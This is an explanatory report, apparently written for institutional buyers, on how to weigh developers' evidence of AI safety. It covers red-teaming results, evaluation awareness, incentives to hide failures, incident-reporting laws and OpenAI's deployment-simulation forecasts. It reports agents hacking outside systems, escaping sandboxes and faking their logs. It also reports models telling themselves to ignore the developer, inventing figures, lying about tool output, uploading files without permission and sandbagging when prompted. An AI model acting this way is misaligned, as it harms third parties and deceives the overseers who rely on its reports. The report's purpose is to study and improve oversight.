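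In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The competition therefore selected for failures that are very hard for users to notice. For example, an agent might mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The customer would then have no reason to complain until the deadline had passed.

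Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to this kind of single-step attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. A few skilled participants also produced a disproportionate share of the successful attacks.

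A low success rate per attempt can still be a high risk if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 39 per cent after 100 attempts and 99 per cent after 1,000. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

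These results go out of date quickly, so the organiser, Gray Swan, repeats the competition with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. The contest with 464 participants had $40,000 in prizes, and in October 2026 Gray Swan announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

Testers can nearly always find a flaw, so how much effort it takes is often more informative than whether they succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical goal of security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

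The UK's AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is good evidence of progress because the same organisation broke both models, so the effort is comparable. Several hours is still not much for a determined group, and AISI found such increases only for certain models and kinds of request.

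Effort figures can also become outdated suddenly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. The hours of manual work reported in a system card may be a poor guide to how long an attacker with such a tool would need.

Results also differ widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, compares the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not provide such help in the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did for less than $300, which almost any criminal could afford. The first two models may still have weaknesses that a better attacker or one with a larger budget would find.

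### Models that recognise a test

In September 2026, after investigating the four break-ins by its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both a simulation and the real internet. Anthropic has since added such a test but thinks its testing probably has other gaps.

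Anthropic's system cards had described milder versions of the same behaviour. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices, a practice it had earlier called unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details. A careful reader could have learned what kind of failure to expect, but not how severe it could become.

More tests would not necessarily solve the problem, because a model may show evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises a test and may behave differently. As an invented example, suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves 20 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. It will misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests, so 100 tests have a 37 per cent chance of finding no misbehaviour. If it never mistakes real work for a test, it will misbehave in 20 per cent of comparable situations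 at the hospital.

Training on honeypots can produce a similar gap without any intent to deceive. Models can also hide their abilities. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found some models could deliberately do badly on a test when testers prompted them to. This finding doesn't show that models do so unprompted.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks nothing in a hacking exercise is real has less reason to hold back, so Anthropic is unsure how well its simulated break-ins predict real behaviour. A model can also be wrong about being in a test, as when Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In follow-up questioning, that model was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A clean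 test result is therefore the strongest evidence of safety when the model had no reason to think anyone was testing it.

### Why red teaming is still worth doing

Despite their criticism, Feffer and colleagues found that all six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Developers can fix such behaviour before the public encounters it. During safety training, Microsoft repeatedly attacked its Phi-3 models and fixed the problems it found. In another case, its team found that an outdated component in a video-processing application could have let an attacker into internal systems, and the developers updated and isolated the component. A buyer who looked only at public scandals would not learn of these fixes.

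Successive system cards can show improvement as well. Anthropic tested how often attackers could hijack its models through web pages when given several attempts at each scenario. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports that the rate fell from 49.36 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Such a large drop is hard to dismiss, though it would be more convincing if the attacks had played no part in training the newer model.

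Red teaming is most valuable for rare, severe harms, which ordinary use barely tests. Perhaps ten in a billion conversations involve a competent person seeking help with a biological weapon. A clean record over a billion conversations would then include only ten relevant trials, and anyone who succeeded would keep quiet. Twenty specialists making 100 attempts each would provide 2,000 trials, and they would report their successes. Their results could not prove that the safeguards work, but they would be far better evidence than a year without scandal.

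### A checklist for system cards

A system card is good evidence of what a developer says it tested but, as Ulurmak and Kurban note, not independent evidence of how the model compares with others. Developers also use different judges and allow different numbers of attempts, so a buyer often can't compare percentages from two cards. The questions below draw partly on a list that Feffer and colleagues wrote for planning exercises. The buyer can ask the developer any that the card leaves unanswered.

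1. Did the testers attack the version on sale, with the same instructions, tools and filters?
2. Which harms did they look for, and which did the developer knowingly leave out? The buyer should compare both lists with the worst things the model could do in its own organisation.
3. Who were the attackers, who paid them, and could they publish their findings without the developer's permission?
4. How many hours did each person have, and what else had these people managed to break? A total number of hours is not enough.
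5. How many attempts did each attacker get at each target, and who or what decided whether an attempt had succeeded?
6. What did the successes cost, how severe were they, and did the developer count partial ones?
7. What did the developer change, and did anyone attack the repaired model with methods that had played no part in the repair?
8. Which findings would have delayed the release, and did the developer decide this before it saw the results?
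9. How often did the model show signs of recognising a test, and how did it behave when it showed none?
10. Does the card describe small, odd failures, such as an agent that looked for passwords it did not need? The buyer should ask what the same behaviour could do with access to its own systems.

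## Weighing what developers gain from silence and what they must report

A buyer who asks a developer these questions relies on honest answers, so it helps to know what the developer gains or loses by giving them. A company that rarely admits to failures may have few of them, or it may have found that it gains more by staying silent. Reporting laws could change that incentive, but so far they cover very few of the failures described above.

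### When only one result is visible

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a general form of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. A bonus for scores gives teachers a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which schools also want but tests measure badly.

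In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort e₁ into a task whose result the employer can measure and effort e₂ into one whose result it can't. The employer pays w + b·x, where w is a fixed wage, b is the bonus rate, and x is the measured result, which equals e₁ plus luck. The worker minds only the total effort, e₁ + e₂. Only effort on the measured task raises the worker's expected pay, so any bonus rate above zero draws all the effort into that task. If the employer needs both tasks done, it may do better to pay no bonus, provided the worker will do a fair amount for a fixed wage.

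The number of scandals an AI developer has is measured, but the harm its model does is not. The expected number of scandals is proportional to the failure rate times the visibility (p·v), so cutting either one tenfold cuts the expected number tenfold. A developer can lower visibility by settling complaints privately, binding testers to secrecy or leaving its logs unread. Training the model to avoid only the failures that can be shown in a screenshot has a similar effect.

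Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a model a billion times a year and it fails harmfully 10,000 times. One failure in 1,000 becomes a scandal, and each scandal costs the developer $10 million. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth would cost $50 million, and cutting the share of failures that become scandals to a tenth would cost $5 million.

| Developer's choice | Harmful failures | Expected scandals | Cost of the work | Cost of scandals | Total cost |
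|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 10 | $0 | $100m | $100m |
| Cut the failure rate | 1,000 | 1 | $50m | $10m | $60m |
| Cut visibility | 10,000 | 1 | $5m | $10m | $15m |
| Cut both | 1,000 | 0.1 | $55m | $1m | $56m |

A developer that cares only about these costs will make failures less visible but won't reduce the failure rate. Once failures are hidden, reducing the rate would cost another $50 million and save only $9 million in scandals. The same safety work would have saved $90 million before the failures were hidden, so hiding them removes most of the commercial reason to prevent them.

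Liability can restore a developer's reason to reduce failures. Suppose each failure does someone $10,000 of harm and the developer has to pay a share of it. Once that share exceeds about 46 per cent, the cheapest choice is to reduce both failures and their visibility. But people can claim only for harm they have noticed and traced to the model, so lower visibility may also reduce what the developer pays.

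These conclusions assume that hiding failures is easier than preventing them. That is doubtful for a chatbot's offensive text, but more plausible for an agent's mistakes in a private test. Developers' staff may also care about safety for its own sake, just as many teachers care about their students' curiosity regardless of what their bonuses reward.

Holmström and Milgrom also found that it can help to give easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. By the same reasoning, a company should give the search for hidden failures to a team that it doesn't judge by press coverage.

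### What companies choose to study

Published research gives some idea of where developers put their effort. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. Over time, the companies' papers focused more on work done before release, such as aligning and testing models, and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. There were large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, and features that make a product persuasive or addictive.

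This pattern fits the model's prediction, but it has other explanations. Companies may study deployed models without publishing the results, and research before release can prevent harm that nobody would have noticed. The set of papers also ends in March 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI published their searches of real conversations. Strauss and colleagues recommended giving outside researchers access to data on deployed models, which would let them see failures even if a company preferred not to look.

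### What companies tell their investors

American companies listed on a stock exchange must tell investors about important risks, but most AI failures don't appear in their official filings, even after the press has covered them.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounted for 86 of the incidents and Meta for 81. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

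| Closest match in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

By the looser count, at most seven incidents reached investors in a recognisable form. Most of the seven involved large sums or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million when it closed its algorithmic house-buying business, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless car company. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors was among the seven. Even the general language was often a poor fit. It mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

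Chincholikar and Chawla caution that none of this shows a company broke the law. Securities rules require companies to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and an embarrassing chatbot reply may not matter to a company of Alphabet's size. The incidents were also already public. The coding involved judgement too, and a second coder disagreed with all three classifications based on legal consequences, although this could only have reduced the total from seven to five.

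The sample left out 243 incidents involving private companies and could not include failures the press never reported. It therefore shows that filings are a poor source of information about known incidents, but it doesn't show how many incidents remain unknown.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Many of these warnings were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk. A hospital that reads such a warning in a developer's annual report learns almost nothing about that developer's models.

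### What the law requires

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe the older rules that may apply. Listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes their personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about safety. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody lost data or money or suffered harm to their health.

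California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law written for such cases. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

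| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event | No, because the known damage was far smaller |
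| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, although the agents did escape control |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Debatable |

The fourth kind excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion may not have applied to OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly than its wording supports, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would still have had to find that the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is a vague standard.

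At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reports that after the hearing, outside investigators published their finding that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding is directly relevant to the fourth category.

Lawmakers had narrowed the threshold on purpose. An analysis by the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". According to the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors also dropped a requirement for independent audits in response to opposition. A narrow definition has some merit, because an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But this definition leaves out an attack on another company that injured nobody.

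SB 53 would do little for a buyer even with a lower threshold. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so a developer could report ten critical incidents and still have a clean public record. The law's strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

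New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found that both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition. An earlier New York bill would have gone further by requiring reports of hacking even when it had only the potential to cause serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

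The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines and explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches.

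| Type of incident under the EU code | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all, because it arguably falls outside the Act's definition and the European Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding.

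All these deadlines start when the developer discovers or becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that never searches its logs may never face one. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. It would probably have met a 15-day deadline, even though the false tip had been on file with the police for more than two months.

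### GovAI's proposals

In September, the research organisation GovAI responded to these gaps with *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. California's law already covers some internal use, but only if the incident meets its threshold. Under GovAI's proposal, an agent that broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone would be much more likely to trigger a report.

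GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. An investigator the company can't restrict this way could examine what its managers knew.

Two further proposals would make it easier to trace a failure to its source. One would require developers to keep specified data, and the other would provide more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. Better identification might have shortened the months when nobody knew who was posting on a German wiki. Developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had carried out the plan and that other companies had learned of the failure.

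The most delicate proposal is a trial of safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the problem they address: a useful report records what failed, which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time, all of which a prosecutor or an injured customer's lawyer could use against the company.

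A safe harbour that is too generous would undo the benefits of liability. In the invented example, a developer that paid for the harm would reduce both the failure rate and the visibility of failures. If reporting a failure removed that liability, the developer would have less reason to prevent the next one. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from a policy institute, suggests protection only from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. A victim could still sue over the harm, but reporting it would not add to the company's legal risk.

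Near misses also need careful handling, since Barnett and Wang's airline figures give reason not to rank companies by them. Matias and Zhang (2026) describe a related problem in New York. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, they argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome and agreeing on standards for their contents. They also point out that a developer can't observe what happens to a model that others have downloaded, so reporting duties should extend to the companies that deploy it.

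### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026, less than two weeks after the wiki incident became public. Under these rules, the company will disclose cases of misalignment even if they have affected nobody outside it. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will publish ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, will take longer. If colleagues decide against disclosing a case, an employee can take it to senior leaders.

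The company released six cases with the framework.

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in the summaries it used to keep track of long tasks, including instructions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol set out to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between sources.
- A model that could not find some earnings figures searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys, tried disposable e-mail accounts and finally made the figures up.
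- Models twice uploaded data or an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises used an internal software store as a message board.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

None of these is a typical scandal. They involve no slurs or threats, and a user could not easily have known that the earnings figures were invented. OpenAI could probably have kept all six private, so publishing them is evidence that avoiding embarrassment is not its only goal.

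The framework is also voluntary, OpenAI decides which track a case belongs to, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. The slowest track covers cases that involve other organisations, though those organisations may need to know soonest. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six cases to October 2025, but OpenAI says it had observed all of them in the previous six months. Both could be right if OpenAI noticed the oldest case long after it happened.

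The next disclosures were delayed. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, before telling the government, according to Fischer and Presta. It then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

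### The US government's process

In October 2026 the US government began to build its own reporting process, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. None of the applications went through.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later, Hoefer reports, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way to do so. The next day, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

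The guidance uses a much lower threshold than California's. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep the agent under human oversight. Nobody outside the company has to be harmed. The visa applications appear to qualify, and the break-in at Hugging Face would too. Misbehavior doesn't count if an outsider tricked the agent into it. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

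Companies following the guidance would preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and strengthen their controls before restarting. They could also report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Developers and the government could learn a lot from these reports, but a buyer would benefit only if the agencies published some of what they learned.

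### Evidence on developers' motives

Nothing so far shows that developers suppress failures deliberately. A company may stay silent because it hasn't looked for failures, wants to finish investigating, or honestly considers a case unimportant. Some of what developers did in 2026 is hard to explain if they cared only about appearances.

The best example is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the release planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It had reportedly shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Such failures are seldom easy to show in a screenshot, and the public had not yet seen the model. OpenAI gave up revenue and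 time to avoid releasing it.

The decision came after a summer of scandals, so fear of another one may have contributed. If it did, the decision would be just as useful to customers, but OpenAI might relax its standards once attention moved elsewhere. A buyer should therefore ask whether later releases must now pass the tests that stopped this one.

Liability and reputation can also push companies to make their models safer. Business customers check at least some of an agent's work, talk to each other and can take their contracts elsewhere. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach, and a company that makes false claims about its safeguards risks a Federal Trade Commission case. These pressures are strongest where someone can notice the harm and trace it. They are weaker for autonomous break-ins, because the main US computer crime law requires proof that the attacker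 intended the access, and Fischer and Presta note that no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

A dispute at OpenAI suggests the opposite, although outsiders can't yet tell which side is right. On 9 October 2026, about three weeks after publishing its framework, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

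The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI may have had good grounds. A company that holds dangerous technical information needs rules about sharing it, and it may be unable to publish its evidence. But if the remaining staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking to an evaluator, fewer failures will come to light, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A buyer could ask METR whether its contacts at the company have become less open since October.

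### Why a developer that reports more can look worse

Economists once had reason to expect that companies could not hide bad news by staying silent. Milgrom made the argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose three developers know that they have had one, five and nine serious incidents. If buyers assume that a silent developer has had the average of five, the developer with one gains by disclosing its count. Buyers then expect the other two to average seven, so the developer with five discloses too. Only the developer with nine stays silent, and buyers can infer its count.

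The argument fails if buyers can't tell whether a silent developer knows its own record, as Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose half of all developers have never searched for incidents, and their records are average. Buyers who reason carefully will now treat silence as a sign of about six incidents. A developer that knows of nine incidents benefits from staying silent, because buyers can't distinguish it from one that never searched.

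Many buyers are even more generous and treat silence as a sign that there were no incidents, so every disclosure hurts the developer that makes it. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. The first finds 90 per cent of them and publishes everything it finds, so the public hears of nine a year. The second finds 10 per cent and publishes half of those, so the public hears of one every two years on average. The first looks 18 times as dangerous as the second, much as the hospital units that discussed mistakes openly appeared to make more of them.

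In July 2026, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and warned that the others' silence did not mean they had avoided such failures. By the end of September, Meta and Google had both confirmed break-ins by their own models. A buyer who chose Meta or Google in July for its cleaner record would have been rewarding it for disclosing later.

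Buyers can change this incentive in their contracts. A hospital could require the developer of a model it uses to report any incident or near miss involving that model, and to search for them at agreed intervals. The hospital could treat prompt reports as part of normal service and penalize only failures that the developer knew about but didn't report, or missed because it skipped the agreed searches.

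## Choosing tests that tell real safety from hidden failure

A test can help a buyer choose between the safety and suppression explanations only if the two predict different results. If a model would pass under both explanations, passing is not evidence for either.

Suppose a developer has fixed a failure that made the news, and a tester repeats the published prompts. To use invented numbers, a safe model might pass 99 per cent of the time, but so might a model that only learned to handle those prompts. Because both models are equally likely to pass, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a buyer who was 50 per cent confident that the model was safe should stay at 50 per cent. If the tester looks for the same failure in an unfamiliar setting, the safe model might pass 90 per cent of the time and the other model 30 per cent. A pass would triple the odds that the model is safe, raising the buyer's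 confidence to 75 per cent, while a fail would divide the odds by seven, lowering it to about 13 per cent.

| Test | Result if the model is safe | Result if failures are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failures the public found | Passes | Passes |
| Move a fixed failure to a new setting | Failure stays rare | Failure returns |
| Audit a random sample of production traffic | Few failures of any kind | Failures that nobody reported |
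| Forecast failure rates before release, then count | Low forecast, and a count that matches it | High forecast, or a count well above it |
| Search old logs harder | Little that is new | Failures that earlier searches missed |
| Plant known faults among the things auditors check | Auditors find the planted faults and little else | Auditors find the planted faults and real ones too |

Before running a test, a buyer should write down what result to expect if the model is safe and what to expect if it has hidden failures, because it is easy to explain away an unwelcome result afterwards. Planting faults in a model also shows how good the auditors are at finding them. If they miss most of the planted faults, their failure to find real ones is weak evidence that the model is safe.

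Anthropic's wider second search of its transcripts, which found no further break-ins, is an example of searching harder.

### Moving a failure that OpenAI had fixed

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a new test, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test gives a model a very hard hacking exercise and puts a copy of the answer on a nearby system that the model has no permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training but had not built training exercises to resemble this test.

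The UK's AISI then gave Astra a related test, a set of simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

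A model with a perfect score on one test failed a similar one 12 per cent of the time. The system card gives no result for Sol on AISI's test, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement carried over to it. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

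In June 2026 OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will fail once people use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe its five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
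3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. AI graders count the replies that show each known kind, and the developer freezes the resulting rates as its forecast.
5. After release, the same graders count failures in real conversations with the new model.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and nine covered misaligned behaviour (such as inventing search results) and evaluation awareness.

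One study compared deployment simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine content categories across three changes of model. In 13 cases, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where the prompts provoked no failures from any of the models and so could not show a change.

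The advantage disappeared when rates changed less. In the other 14 cases, simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and observed failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of failure category and model release, measured on a logarithmic scale because some failures were hundreds of times as common as others. Common failures tend to stay common, however, so a forecast of no change could also have a high correlation. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

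### Where the forecasts failed

The hardest comparison was with a forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable the actual number of failures would be if the forecast were correct. If the forecast rate is q and the graders find K failures in N replies, the score is −[K·ln q + (N − K)·ln(1 − q)]/N. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that treats a common failure as rare scores very badly.

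Simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of its best and worst results, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
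| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, meaning misstating or inventing their output, became about three times as common. Few users could have noticed, because they seldom see that output. The simulation predicted the rise almost exactly, while the no-change forecast missed it.

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became more than three times as common, about 21 times the predicted rate.

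Simulation came closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast did in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much, so it can't rely on simulation only for those. It could treat a large forecast change as a reason to investigate before release.

The researchers looked for the source of the errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had already had with it. Because these were messages the model had actually received, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was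 the main cause.

Only the first version of the GPT-5.4 forecast was made before the model's release. The researchers registered it on 6 March 2026 and replaced it on 20 April, after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecast to fit. They later corrected two errors that had made their method look better, and reported how the corrections weakened their results. The forecasts for the two earlier releases were retrospective.

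The researchers excluded business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A hospital would probably use a business account or direct access and attach files, so these failure rates may not apply to it.

OpenAI says its experiments also could not measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs at that rate would happen about 5,000 times in a product that handles a billion messages.

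Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers' audit, which looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, would have found it before release if OpenAI had run the audit then. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The calculator hacking result gives that assumption little support, because it is a single success with a fairly common failure.

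### How often models notice a test

Replayed conversations have an important advantage over invented ones: they look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 by asking separate copies of the model whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They also had monitors check the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any thoughts about how it would be graded or overseen.

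| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Thinks about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The copies apparently recognised tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations they mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or doing homework.

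Models showed slightly less test awareness in simulation than in real use. A reply to a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger that awareness.

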